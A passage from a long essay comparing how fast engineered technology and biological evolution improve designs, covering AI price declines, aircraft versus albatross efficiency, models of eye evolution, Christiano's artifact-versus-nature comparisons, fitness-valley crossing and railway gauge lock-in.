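The price of AI has fallen even faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, which is 2.6 million darwins.

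Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of AI is falling at four times the pace of DNA sequencing, six times that of computing, 18 times that of lithium batteries and 54 times that of electricity in the century up to 1973. These ratios make sense if they compare rates of change in the logarithm of price, just as darwins measure the rate of change in the logarithm of a trait's size. They would then mean that electricity became about 5% cheaper each year and batteries about 13%.

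The rate for AI varies a lot with the test and the score. In Roodman and Bye's example, the cost of answering a PhD-level science question at 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, while a steady 13-fold yearly fall would have produced less than a 50-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of yearly falls ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

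The table puts some of these rates together. The rows for animals and tools come from Perreault's fitted model.

| What changes | Measured over | Rate in darwins |
|---|---|---|
| Animal bodies | 1,000 years | 61 |
| Tools and other artifacts | 1,000 years | 349 |
| Animal bodies | 50 years | about 650 |
| Tools and other artifacts | 50 years | about 2,100 |
| Price of electricity | 100 years | about 47,000 |
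| Anything that doubles every two years | 50 years | 347,000 |
| Cost of a given AI score | about 3 years | 2.6 million |

The chips changed about 500 times as fast as organisms when both are measured over 50 years. Comparing the chips with fossils that changed at a fraction of a darwin raises the ratio to about a million, but the fossil rates are averages over millions of years, and no technology has a record that long. A chip that doubled its transistors every two years for a million years would need 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them, far more than there are atoms in the universe.

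Even the factor of 500 compares different kinds of quantity. Perreault used lengths, widths and thicknesses, which can't change very far before the object stops working. An arrowhead can't shrink to a thousandth of its length and still be useful, but the price of a computation can fall that far without making the computation less useful. The rate also depends on which quantity we use to measure the same progress. When twice as many transistors fit into the same area, each one is only about 30% narrower, so measuring width instead of number halves the rate to 173,000 darwins.

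The choice of examples also affects the comparison, because people collect long price records for technologies that turned out to be important, and they usually plot the feature that engineers were working hardest to improve. Researchers did not choose clay pipe stems for their success as a technology.

### Change without improvement

Perreault's rates measure how much something changes, regardless of direction, so they don't measure improvement. A pipe stem that gets narrower isn't necessarily better, and a pot that gets 10% thicker counts about as much as one that gets 10% thinner, whether or not it cooks food faster. The same is true of rates for beaks. If beaks deepen in a drought and shrink again when the rain returns, both changes may help the birds at the time, but the beaks end up the size they were at the start.

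Price and performance trends are closer to what people mean by improvement, because buyers generally want more for less. Biologists have no equally general measure of improvement in animals. Fitness comes closest, but it depends on the surroundings, including rivals that are also evolving. A gazelle population may get faster for thousands of generations and still lose just as many animals to cheetahs, because the cheetahs have been getting faster too. Its speed would then show steady improvement while its survival showed none.

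We also can't tell from these measurements how much of culture's speed comes from foresight. Perreault expected culture to be faster partly because people can pass a technique to anyone they meet, which takes no foresight, and partly because they can change it on purpose before passing it on, which may take a good deal. The people who made the arrowheads in his sample could do both, so the effects can't be separated.

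Comparing old tools with modern technology is a little more informative. Over 50 years, something that doubles every two years changes about 170 times as fast as a typical artifact in Perreault's sample. The makers of stone points had culture and ordinary good sense, but no equations for how a point would fly, while chip designers simulate a circuit before anyone makes it. The factor of 170 is not a fair estimate of what better models add, because chip designers also have writing, far more colleagues and customers, and factories that can produce the next version within months, and the two-year doubling time comes from one of the fastest-improving features of one of the fastest-improving technologies.

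## Flight, vision and other problems solved by both

Animals and machines both fly and see, and we can score the results in the same units. This allows a closer comparison than chips and arrowheads, which do such different jobs that we can learn little about their makers from the ratio between their rates of change. The scores can help us judge how quickly engineers improved their designs and, separately, whether those designs are now better than nature's. A technology that doubles its performance every ten years can still perform worse than an animal if it began a thousand times worse.

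AI Impacts planned to study both questions for 32 abilities, such as hovering and storing energy. One aim was to find out how long engineers take to get from half of nature's best performance to twice nature's best. Its figures for flight are the most useful here.

### Two animals and nine machines

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) uses two measures. One is the distance a flyer covers per unit of energy. The other multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, so a large aircraft scores higher than a lighter flyer that covers the same distance per unit of energy. The table shows the middle estimates on both measures for the two animals and six of the machines.

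| Flyer | Year | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 1903 | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Vickers Vimy bomber | 1917 | 0.17 | 0.038 |
| P-51 Mustang fighter | 1940 | 0.38 | 0.083 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 1979 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1988 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aircraft) | 2003 | 0.12 | 32 |
| Monarch butterfly | – | 0.21 | 350,000 |
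| Wandering albatross | – | 2.2 | 240 |

By the first of these columns, the 747-400 is about 15 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer. That improvement took about 85 years, averaging 3% a year, or about 31,000 darwins. In Perreault's model, animal bodies typically change at about 650 darwins over 50 years, so aircraft improved nearly 50 times as fast. Most of the gain came early. The Mustang was nine times as efficient as the Wright Flyer, and the next 48 years added another factor of 1.6.

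Engineers had still not matched the albatross's efficiency, though. It scores 1.4 to 3.0 kg·m/J (mass times distance per unit of energy), two to eight times the 747-400's 0.39 to 0.83. By distance alone, the monarch butterfly flies 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per joule as the best machine, a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. Katja Grace, who edited the study, wrote in *Flights of wonder* that "Evolution mostly won" and that a monarch can probably fly 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry.

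The butterfly flies about 170 million times as far per joule as the 747, mostly because it is smaller. AI Impacts' figures imply that the butterfly weighs about 0.6 grams and the 747 about 290 tonnes, nearly 500 million times as much. Per kilogram, the 747 is therefore about three times as efficient.

### How much of the albatross's score is wind

A short calculation shows what the mass-based score measures. In level flight through still air, a wing has to produce lift equal to the flyer's weight, and the drag is that weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio. The energy needed per metre depends on the drag, so

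mass × distance / energy = efficiency × lift-to-drag ratio / *g*

Here efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that goes into pushing the flyer forward, and *g* is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 metres per second squared. A 747 with a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 and an efficiency of 35% gets 0.61, the same as AI Impacts' middle estimate. An albatross with a ratio of about 20, whose muscles turn roughly a fifth of its food energy into work, gets 0.4.

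The albatross's real score is several times higher because the wind supplies much of the power. Wind is slower just above the waves than higher up. The bird climbs into the wind, gaining airspeed as the headwind strengthens, then turns and dives. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New Research Unlocks Clues About the Iconic Flight of the Wandering Albatross* (2022) explains that albatrosses also use updrafts and turbulence and hardly flap at all. According to National Geographic's *How giant birds can fly nearly 10,000 miles in one go*, this soaring gives the bird about ten times the propulsive force it could get by flapping.

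The score leaves out the energy the albatross gets from the wind. In *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, Fernandez divides the bird's average ground speed, 12 metres a second, by the power its own body uses, about 50 watts. This gives 240 metres per kilojoule, which he multiplies by weights from 5.9 to 12.7 kilograms. The top of the resulting range is probably too high, since it combines the weight of the heaviest birds with an average bird's energy use.

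AI Impacts excluded gliders because it considered only flyers that power themselves. If we scored a glider as Fernandez scored the albatross, we would count only the energy from the pilot's food. A glider and pilot weighing 500 kilograms, travelling at 42 metres a second while the pilot uses 120 watts, would score 175 kg·m/J once in the air. That is almost 60 times the albatross's best score. Glider pilots have flown more than 3,000 kilometres in a day.

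Engineered aircraft can also score well without wind. By the formula above, an electric motor glider with a lift-to-drag ratio of 40 that turns 70% of its battery's energy into thrust would score about 2.9. Counting the fuel burned at a power station to charge the battery lowers the score to a little over 1, still more than twice what the albatross could score on muscle power alone. So for large flyers, engineers have probably overtaken evolution in energy efficiency, although the airliner in the study doesn't show it.

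Newer airliners change the comparison only a little, since they burn roughly a fifth less fuel than the ones they replaced. Solar power makes a bigger difference. Airbus's Zephyr, a drone that weighs about as much as a person, stayed in the air for 64 days in 2022 without using any fuel.

Small animals can still fly much farther than drones of similar size. A hummingbird can cross the Gulf of Mexico without stopping, while a drone of the same weight usually has to land within minutes. Much of the difference comes from energy storage, since a gram of fat holds about 40 times as much energy as a gram of lithium battery. AI Impacts wanted to include very small drones but found no data on them. For gliding alone, measurements of birds are too uncertain to show whether birds are more or less efficient than drones of similar size.

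Aircraft surpassed birds in speed and payload long ago. A 747 cruises about 20 times as fast as the average albatross, and the freight version can carry over 100 tonnes.

### Are birds' wings the best possible?

If an albatross is hard to beat, its wings might be close to perfect. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*. They drew a grid of 506 wing outlines covering the range of real bird wings and slightly beyond. They discarded 75 impossible shapes and scored the rest on four measures, including slenderness, because long, thin wings reduce the energy needed to fly. Then they placed the wings of 1,139 bird species on the grid.

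Hummingbirds had nearly the best shapes for agile flight, and penguins, which use their wings to swim, also did well. Most songbirds were not close to the best shape on any measure. Albatrosses and other ocean soarers averaged only 65% similarity to the best outline for slenderness. Walters said that for many birds, "good enough is good enough when it comes to flight" (University of Bristol, *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds*).

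This seems to support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that organisms stay far from physical limits. They attribute the shortfall to selection's difficulty in reaching better designs, but the study points to another cause. Distantly related birds that fly in similar ways often have similar wings, so ancestry explains little of the variation, which would be surprising if selection had been too slow to reshape wings. Walters and colleagues suggest that wings fall short of the limits because they serve several purposes. An albatross has to land to nest and then take off again, sometimes without wind, and longer, thinner wings would make both harder.

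In *Nightjars trade off cruising speed efficiency for hovering capabilities*, Hedenström (2026) describes a similar compromise. Nightjars migrate long distances but also hover to catch insects. In a wind tunnel, they generated lift less efficiently at cruising speed, probably because their broad wingtips suit slow flight. In *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization*, Fadel, Milla Carmona and colleagues (2025) compared 298 forewings of bees, ants, wasps and sawflies with 494 theoretical ones. The real wings clustered among the moderate performers.

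The best wing outline on a grid isn't the best that physics allows. The most slender optimum that Walters and colleagues found had an aspect ratio (wingspan squared divided by wing area) of 13.8. Competition gliders have ratios above 30. They have carbon-fibre wings that don't have to flap or fold, and they can rely on a runway.

### How long an eye might take to evolve

In 1994, the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated that a patch of light-sensitive cells could evolve into an eye like a fish's in fewer than 364,000 generations.

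They start with a flat layer of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one. This patch detects brightness but forms no image. It first sinks into a cup, whose walls shade each cell from light on one side, so the animal can tell roughly where light is coming from. Once the cup is deep, narrowing its opening sharpens the image further, as in a pinhole camera, but lets in less light. The transparent material in the opening then grows denser towards the middle and becomes a lens, which focuses the image without such a small opening. Each change lets the eye see slightly finer detail.

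Nilsson and Pelger broke this sequence into steps that each changed a length, width or density by 1%, and needed 1,829 of them. Multiplied together, the steps amount to a change by a factor of 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or about 80 million, spread over many parts of the eye. They then estimated how far selection could move a trait in one generation:

change = heritability × strength of selection × variation = 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005

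In words, half of the differences between animals are heritable, the animals that breed are on average a hundredth of a standard deviation better than the whole population, and the standard deviation is 1% of the trait's size. The time needed is then

ln(80 million) / 0.00005 ≈ 364,000 generations

That is less than half a million years for a small sea animal that breeds once a year, and it would be about nine million for an animal that breeds as slowly as people do.

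Nilsson and Pelger called their estimate pessimistic because they assumed such weak selection. When only the better half of a population breeds, selection is about 80 times stronger than they assumed. But the estimate is also optimistic, because in their model finer vision always helps and no trait ever changes back. Traits in the model change at 50 darwins if a generation takes a year, close to Perreault's 61 darwins for animals over 1,000 years. Real traits rarely sustain that rate for hundreds of thousands of years, because their direction of change keeps reversing.

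The writer David Berlinski attacked Nilsson and Pelger's model in the magazine *Commentary* in 2003. In the copy that Nemonemini posted as *Berlinski--A Scientific Scandal Part II From Commentary* (2003), he asks where the light-sensitive cells came from and why the patch contains no nerves or blood vessels, though he is willing to set those questions aside. He also objected, correctly, that people kept calling the work a computer simulation. *The Evolution of Complex Organs*, an article for biology teachers, makes the same correction. Nilsson and Pelger worked out one path and its length, but they did not simulate a population finding that path.

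Rhodes (2007) did use a simulated search in *Approximating the Evolution Time of the Eye*, an undergraduate physics thesis. Rhodes concluded that a model with a fixed path underestimates the time at least fivefold, because it ignores populations that get stuck on dead ends. Five times as long would still be only 1.8 million generations, and animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years.

The model also leaves out the nervous system, which is a more serious gap. Chang, Abalusi and colleagues varied the model's assumptions in *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* and found preliminary support for its result. They also warned that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye, and an eye is no use to an animal that cannot process the image.

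Nilsson has since worked on a simulation that addresses this. *What if eye…?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025) let eyes and behaviour evolve together in simulated animals. Those that had to find their way through a maze evolved many simple eyes spread around the body, somewhat like an insect's compound eye, while those that had to tell objects apart evolved sharp camera-type eyes. Lauren Sumner-Rooney, a biologist who did not take part, says in MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved?* that this is much closer to how biology works than earlier models of vision alone. The simulation doesn't give a new estimate in years, though.

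### Cameras and eyes

Photography is about 200 years old. Dividing 364,000 years by 200 suggests that engineers were about 1,800 times faster, or three orders of magnitude. But the two histories cover different halves of the problem. The eye in the model starts with a light detector and has to evolve the optics, while the first photographers had to invent a detector to put in a dark box with a lens, which artists had used for centuries.

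People improved cameras very quickly. In about 1827, Nicéphore Niépce needed at least eight hours to record the view from his window. By the 1880s, photographers could capture a sunlit street in about a twenty-fifth of a second, so exposure times had halved roughly every three years. Kodak's 1975 prototype digital camera recorded 10,000 pixels, and some phones now record 200 million.

Whether cameras have overtaken the eye depends on the measure. These are approximate figures for a person's eye and for current cameras:

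| Measure | Human eye | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail | About 120 light-sensitive cells per degree at the centre, far fewer elsewhere | About 100 pixels per degree across the whole picture, in a 50-megapixel phone |
| Range of brightness | Roughly a billionfold, given time to adjust | About 16,000-fold in one exposure, and more when the camera combines several |
| Faint light | Cells can respond to single photons, but most photons entering the eye have no effect | The best sensors count single photons and catch over 80% of them at some wavelengths |
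| Speed | Flicker looks steady above about 60 flashes a second | 240 frames a second in many phones, over a million in laboratories |
| Power | A few thousandths of a watt for the retina | A tenth of a watt or more for a phone's sensor during video |

Cameras are faster than the eye and sharper away from the centre of the image, and the best ones work better in faint light. The eye uses far less power, and its retina does some of the image processing. Only the centre of the eye's view is sharp, but the eye makes up for this by moving. Fstoppers' *Why Cameras Still Cannot See What Your Eyes See* describes how the eye jumps from point to point and adjusts to the brightness of each, while the brain combines the glances into one scene. A camera that records the whole scene at once has to capture both the sky and the shadows in a single exposure, unless it takes several pictures and merges them.

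### Christiano's table

The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared artifacts with their natural counterparts on a wider set of problems when Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, was a leading AI chip. He roughly estimated that artifacts typically needed 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass to match the natural version, and that the cost of manufacturing them was worse by another factor of 100 to 10,000.

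| Artifact | Measure | Compared with nature |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Moving machines | Energy use | 100 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| V100 chip | Computation per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 chip | Energy to make | 10,000 times worse |
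| Fuel production | Time to repay the energy of making the equipment | 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Time to repay the energy of making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Solar panel | Share of sunlight converted | 10 times better |

Several of these estimates don't hold up well. Christiano estimated that a dialysis machine averages 170 watts over a week and guessed that kidneys use half a watt, since they make up about 0.5% of the body's mass. But kidneys use far more energy than most tissue and need about six watts, which cuts the gap to less than 30-fold. He estimated the energy needed to make a solar panel by dividing its price by the price of electricity, which counts wages and profits as energy. Direct estimates suggest that a panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it. The fastest-growing water plants double in half a day, which is still faster, but by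 less than a thousandfold.

The camera estimate relied on a sensor from 2003, and current sensors beat the eye on several of the same measures. Chips have also improved. Christiano assumed the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, which made it about 300 times as efficient as a V100 before adjustments. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second on 1,000 watts. At that peak rate, the brain is only about 11 times as efficient as the B200, though chips rarely run at their peak. If the brain performs only 10¹² operations per second, the lowest estimate mentioned earlier, the B200 is 90 times as efficient as the brain.

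Christiano was struck by how similar the gaps seemed. If artifacts always trailed organisms by about the same factor, we could use that factor to estimate how much hardware a machine would need to match a brain. But gaps close at very different speeds, so even if they were all similar in one year, they would not stay similar for long. Christiano estimated that chips became about 1,000 times as energy-efficient between 2000 and the V100, while aircraft gained less than a factor of two between the Mustang and the 747-400.

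The choice of cases also affects the result. Christiano's list consists almost entirely of problems that living bodies had already solved, which favours evolution. But he points out that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the original would often be useless, so nobody builds one. The list therefore omits the organs that engineers are worst at copying, which favours design.

Aircraft and birds also serve different goals. Airlines, unlike albatrosses, have paying passengers and hourly crew and aircraft costs, so they burn extra fuel to arrive sooner. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as weak evidence about how efficient animals or machines could become.

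Animals also have to grow, repair themselves and reproduce, which limits their wings and eyes just as it limits the hardness of their skin. Comparing only flight or vision puts animals at a disadvantage, since they might fly or see better without these demands. Comparing manufacturing cost gives them an advantage, because a body that grows its own parts needs no factory. Christiano estimated that building the tissue of a human brain takes about two kilowatt-hours of energy, roughly what an electric oven uses in an hour.

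## Designs that gradual evolution rarely reaches

Yudkowsky uses the freely rotating wheel as an example of a design that engineers find easy but evolution has almost never produced, because a half-formed wheel is so rarely useful. To reach such a design, a lineage would have to cross a fitness valley, meaning it would pass through intermediate forms that are less fit than the one it started from.

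When Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, he wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", though innumerable other peaks may be higher (quoted in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, 2023).

### Waiting for two mutations

Suppose an improvement needs two particular mutations, and either one alone is useless or harmful. At the earlier rate of one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, each mutation arises about once every 100 generations in a population of a million, but both arise in the same newborn only about once every 10¹⁰ generations. Most of these double mutants' lines die out. If only one in 100 survives, the wait is 10¹² generations, which at one generation a year is about 70 times the age of the universe.

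Real populations do much better, because the first mutation can persist until the second occurs. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) calculated how long this takes without sex in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*. A harmless mutation usually disappears within a few generations, but about one in *T* lasts for *T* generations and has roughly *T* carriers by then. About *T*² carriers have been born by that point, and the second mutation could have occurred in any of them.

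If the pair gives a 1% advantage, it has about a 1% chance of spreading in their model. The first mutation's carriers therefore need about 10¹⁰ births to produce a pair that spreads, so the mutation has to last about 100,000 generations. One in 100,000 does. Since the first mutation arises every 100 generations, the average wait is 10 million generations, a hundred thousand times shorter than waiting for both at once. In general,

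wait ≈ 1 / (*Nμ*√(*μs*)) generations

where *N* is the population size, *μ* is the mutation rate and *s* is the advantage of the pair.

This result has conditions. The first mutation has to arise less than once per generation, and the population has to be well above 1/√(*μs*), or 100,000 here. The first mutation's cost, written *δ*, also has to be well below 2√(*μs*), which is only 0.002%. If the cost is higher, selection removes the carriers before they become numerous, and the wait becomes *δ*/(*Nμ*²*s*). These are the waits in a population of a million when the finished combination gives a 1% advantage:

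| Mutations needed | Cost of the intermediate steps | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 10,000 |
| Two | None | 10 million |
| Two | 0.1% | 1 billion |
| Three | None | About 110 million |
| Three | 0.1% | 100 trillion |

A design that needs three mutations instead of two takes 11 times longer to evolve if the intermediate steps are harmless, and 100,000 times longer if they reduce fitness by 0.1%. Harmful intermediate steps are therefore a much bigger obstacle than the number of mutations.

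The calculated waits are also for one exact combination, and they would be shorter if others worked too. Some proteins switch genes on by binding to short DNA sequences. In *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear*, Durrett and Schmidt calculated how long a particular eight-letter sequence of this kind would take to appear in a given stretch of human DNA. If nothing in the stretch already matches seven of the eight letters, the average is 650 million years. But proteins can bind to an imperfect match, and if seven of the eight letters are enough, the average falls to about 60,000 years. Weissman and colleagues add that there are far more possible pairs of mutations than single ones. A population near a peak might therefore find a useful pair before a useful single mutation, but nobody knows what share of pairs are useful.

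Some populations do cross fitness valleys. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* cites cases in cancers, microbes and pandemic viruses in which a harmful mutation became harmless or helpful when combined with a second mutation.

### What sex changes

Most animals reproduce sexually, which can make fitness valleys either easier or much harder to cross. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that a little mixing of genes helps because it can bring together mutations that arose in different individuals. At best, this shortens the time needed to cross a valley by several orders of magnitude.

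Frequent mixing can be disastrous. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, sex splits up about half of the pairs that a parent would otherwise pass on whole, and a 1% advantage can't make up for that. The pair can spread only after both mutations have become common by chance. If each is harmful alone, this becomes less likely as the population grows, and the wait increases roughly as

e^(*Nδ*²/*s*)

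With a population of a million, a disadvantage of 0.1% and an advantage of 1%, the exponent is 100 and the wait is more than 10⁴³ generations. The formula is rough, but even an exponent a third as large would mean a wait of about 10¹⁴ generations.

A small population can do better. Among 1,000 animals, a 0.1% disadvantage has a weak effect compared with chance, so the first mutation can drift until every animal has it. The second mutation is then helpful on its own. By Weissman and colleagues' formulas, the whole process takes about 180 million generations, which is slow but possible.

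Mutations that normally have no effect can build up in a population until a change in conditions exposes them all together. *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation* (2013) uses a simple model to show that populations can also cross wide fitness valleys this way. Any particular combination is rare, but 1,000 hidden mutations can form about 166 million sets of three, and only one set has to be useful.

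Any of these waits would end eventually, so whether a design is unreachable or just slow to reach depends on the time available. An animal lineage that breeds once a year would have had roughly 600 million generations since animals first appeared, so a design that takes 10 million generations is slow to reach, while one that takes 10⁴³ is practically unreachable. Microbes may reach the same design easily because their populations are so large. There may be around 10²⁰ *E. coli* alive at any time, and even if their mutation rate is only 10⁻¹⁰ per DNA letter, some cell acquires any given pair of mutations about once per generation.

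### Why no animal has wheels

An animal may also lack a design because the design would not be useful to it, or because its body could not grow and repair such a structure. In these cases, there is no better design for evolution to reach.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* counts three freely rotating wheels in nature, all molecular. One is in ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule most cells use to carry energy. The other two turn the whip-like tails of bacteria and of archaea, another group of single-celled microbes. Structural studies since 2020 suggest that the small units driving the bacterial tail also rotate, which could raise the count. Some clams and snails also have a rod that spins in the stomach to help with digestion, but they secrete it rather than growing it from living tissue.

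A wheel made of living tissue would be very hard to maintain. Blood vessels and nerves running into it would twist until they broke. Muscles couldn't turn it directly, because a muscle has to attach to both parts it moves. The molecular wheels avoid these problems because they assemble themselves from proteins and need no blood supply.

Wheels would also be less useful to animals than to us. They work best on smooth, hard ground, and people in parts of the Middle East and North Africa largely replaced carts with pack camels for centuries. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some agile robots have wheels on the ends of their legs and can still climb over rocks. They add that ATP synthase, a rotating enzyme, is extremely efficient, so wheels can be useful in biology. They conclude that the main obstacle is the lack of an evolutionary path.

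Evolution did produce molecular wheels, apparently by combining parts that already had other uses. The archaeal tail, for instance, seems to have developed from hair-like fibres. Evolution may have failed to produce larger wheels mainly because bodies grow as connected tissue, whereas a cart builder can make the wheel and the axle separately. That advantage comes from the way humans manufacture things and doesn't require much foresight.

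### The giraffe's nerve and the backward retina

The recurrent laryngeal nerve connects the brain to the voice box. In a giraffe, it runs down the neck, loops around the main artery near the heart and climbs back up, about 15 feet in all. According to the supplement, signals take 10 to 20 times longer than necessary. At 50 metres a second, a typical speed for a fast nerve, a signal covers that distance in about a tenth of a second.

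Fish have a corresponding nerve that runs straight to the gills, passing behind a blood vessel. As their descendants' necks lengthened and their hearts moved into the chest, the vessel dragged the nerve along. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that rerouting it would take a handful of changes at once, none of them useful alone.

But just under 1% of people have a more direct nerve on the right side, because the artery that normally holds the nerve down developed in a different place. In these people, the artery usually runs behind the gullet, where it sometimes makes swallowing difficult. Direct nerves are far rarer on the left, where the nerve loops around the aorta.

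The benefit of a shorter nerve may also be tiny. If it saved one giraffe in a million from choking, its selection coefficient would be about a millionth. Chance would outweigh so small an advantage in any population much below a million, and there are only about 100,000 giraffes. The nerve is good evidence that selection does not plan ahead, but weaker evidence that a deep fitness valley blocks the shorter route.

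The vertebrate retina looks like a worse mistake. Its nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells, so light has to pass through them, and they leave the eye through a hole that creates a blind spot. Octopus eyes evolved separately, with the fibres behind the cells, so they have no blind spot.

The vertebrate arrangement has benefits, though. It places the light-sensitive cells against a layer that recycles their pigment and digests their worn-out parts, with a rich blood supply just behind it. In 2007, Kristian Franze and colleagues found that long cells in the guinea pig retina act like optical fibres, carrying light through the nerve layers with little scattering. Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson argued in 2022 that the arrangement also saves space. An eye needs a gap between its lens and its light-sensitive cells to focus, and vertebrates can put nerve cells in part of that gap.

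The vertebrate retina's backward arrangement impairs vision only slightly, because each eye covers the other's blind spot and the nerve layers are thinnest where vision is sharpest. A gradual path to the octopus's arrangement is hard to imagine, since an eye with a half-turned retina would probably see badly, so vertebrates may well be stuck with their design. An engineer who turned the retina around would also lose some of the current design's advantages.

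### Iron and diamond

The supplement explains why animals are mostly made of protein rather than something stronger. A protein chain holds its folded shape mainly through weak attractions, at most a tenth as strong as the bonds in iron or diamond. This weakness helps evolution, because a protein with a small change often still works, but slightly differently. A rigid structure would offer fewer useful small changes. Evolution has still produced some materials with many strong bonds, such as wood and bone.

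Evolution has also produced animals with iron minerals in their scales or teeth. A snail that lives by hot springs on the floor of the Indian Ocean has scales coated with iron sulphides, though one population, in water that contains little iron, lacks the coating. Limpets scrape rocks with teeth full of iron-oxide fibres, which are stronger than most steel. Metallic iron, by contrast, would take a lot of energy to extract and would rust in body fluids.

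Diamond would be even harder for an animal's body to use. It is brittle, and factories make it under very high pressure or at several hundred degrees. Cells would have to build it at body temperature and remodel it as the animal grew, as they constantly do with bone.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that cells could in principle build a tiny arm that places atoms one by one. They argue that natural selection would be unlikely to produce the arm because it would be useless until complete. If such an arm is possible, it is a better example of a valley than the wheel. But engineers have not built one either, so it is not yet evidence that they reach such designs more easily than natural selection does.

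### Paths around the valleys

Some biologists think most valleys have a way around them. A gene 1,000 letters long has 3,000 neighbours on the landscape, because each letter can change to any of three others. In the 1990s, the theorist Sergey Gavrilets argued that having this many neighbours connects the good designs. If one in 1,000 versions works well, and the working versions are scattered at random, each has about three working neighbours. Most working versions then belong to one huge network, and a population can drift through it without becoming less fit.

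The biologist Andreas Wagner has studied how such networks help populations find new traits. *The Diversity Paradox* (2011) describes an experiment by his group on ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. Populations that had accumulated hidden mutations adapted faster to a new target molecule than populations that had not.

Computer experiments show how much the intermediate steps matter. In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved self-copying programs that earned extra running time by performing logical operations. The shortest version of the hardest operation that the researchers could write took 19 instructions. That operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest. Some programs evolved it despite a temporary loss of fitness. In one lineage, a mutation that cut fitness by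 more than half turned out to be essential to the hardest operation, which appeared with the next mutation. The researchers chose the rewards, though, and natural environments may not reward the intermediate steps in the same way.

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues edited nine letters of an *E. coli* gene that can provide resistance to the antibiotic trimethoprim. They measured a real landscape by testing how well bacteria with almost every one of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible versions grew with the drug present.

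The landscape had 514 peaks, most of them low ones where a population could get stuck, but over 75% of simulated populations reached one of the 74 high peaks. A typical high peak could be reached by uphill steps from over 90,000 versions, compared with only 28 for a typical low peak. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares the high peaks to Mount Fuji, with its wide slopes, rather than the Matterhorn. The shortest uphill path to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, only slightly more than the 6.06 needed if valleys had not mattered.

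According to *How far can you go?*, a second study of the same enzyme found that most starting sequences had an uphill path to the highest peak. But the study varied only nine letters of one gene, in bacteria that already had a working enzyme. Papkou and colleagues also left out almost half of the versions, mostly ones that didn't work and had no working neighbour. Their result shows that many peaks need not trap a population that is improving an existing part, but it is weak evidence about how easily evolution can produce a new organ.

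Gene duplication could offer a safe way across a valley, since the spare copy is free to change. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a test in which *E. coli* with one or two copies of a fluorescent protein gene evolved towards a new colour. Bacteria with two copies accumulated more mutations but did not consistently evolve the colour faster. One copy often stopped working before it could become useful.

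### How engineers get stuck

Engineers also get locked into old designs. When Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Western Railway in the 1830s, he set the rails about seven feet apart instead of the usual four feet eight and a half inches. His trains were faster in official trials in 1845, but Britain already had about seven times as much track in the narrower gauge. Parliament made the narrower gauge the standard for most new lines in 1846.

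The Great Western Railway eventually had to give up its broad gauge, and in one weekend in May 1892 more than 4,000 workers moved the rails on its last long stretch of broad track. This sort of change is the hardest for natural selection to produce, because changing only the track or only the trains would leave the trains unable to run. Planning let the company change the track and trains together. But it did so to match its neighbours, even though the broad gauge had performed better in the trials.

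Researchers, too, may have to go through worse results to reach better ones. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* (2012) compares choosing experiments to searching a rugged landscape, and cites a simulation in which reaching nearly a third of the improved variants required going through worse ones. People can choose to accept worse results for a while, but they need some reason to expect better ones later, and someone has to pay for the work in the meantime. A company that sells each version of its product may be unable to afford a bad one.

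Engineers also still can't build a self-reproducing machine the size of a butterfly, as Yudkowsky conceded in 2007. A caterpillar turns leaves into wings, eyes and eventually eggs, while even a simple drone depends on mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Butterflies prove that such a machine is physically possible, so engineers may only need more time to build one. Evolution took more than three billion years to get from the first cells to the first butterflies.

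## How the cost of testing sets the pace of design

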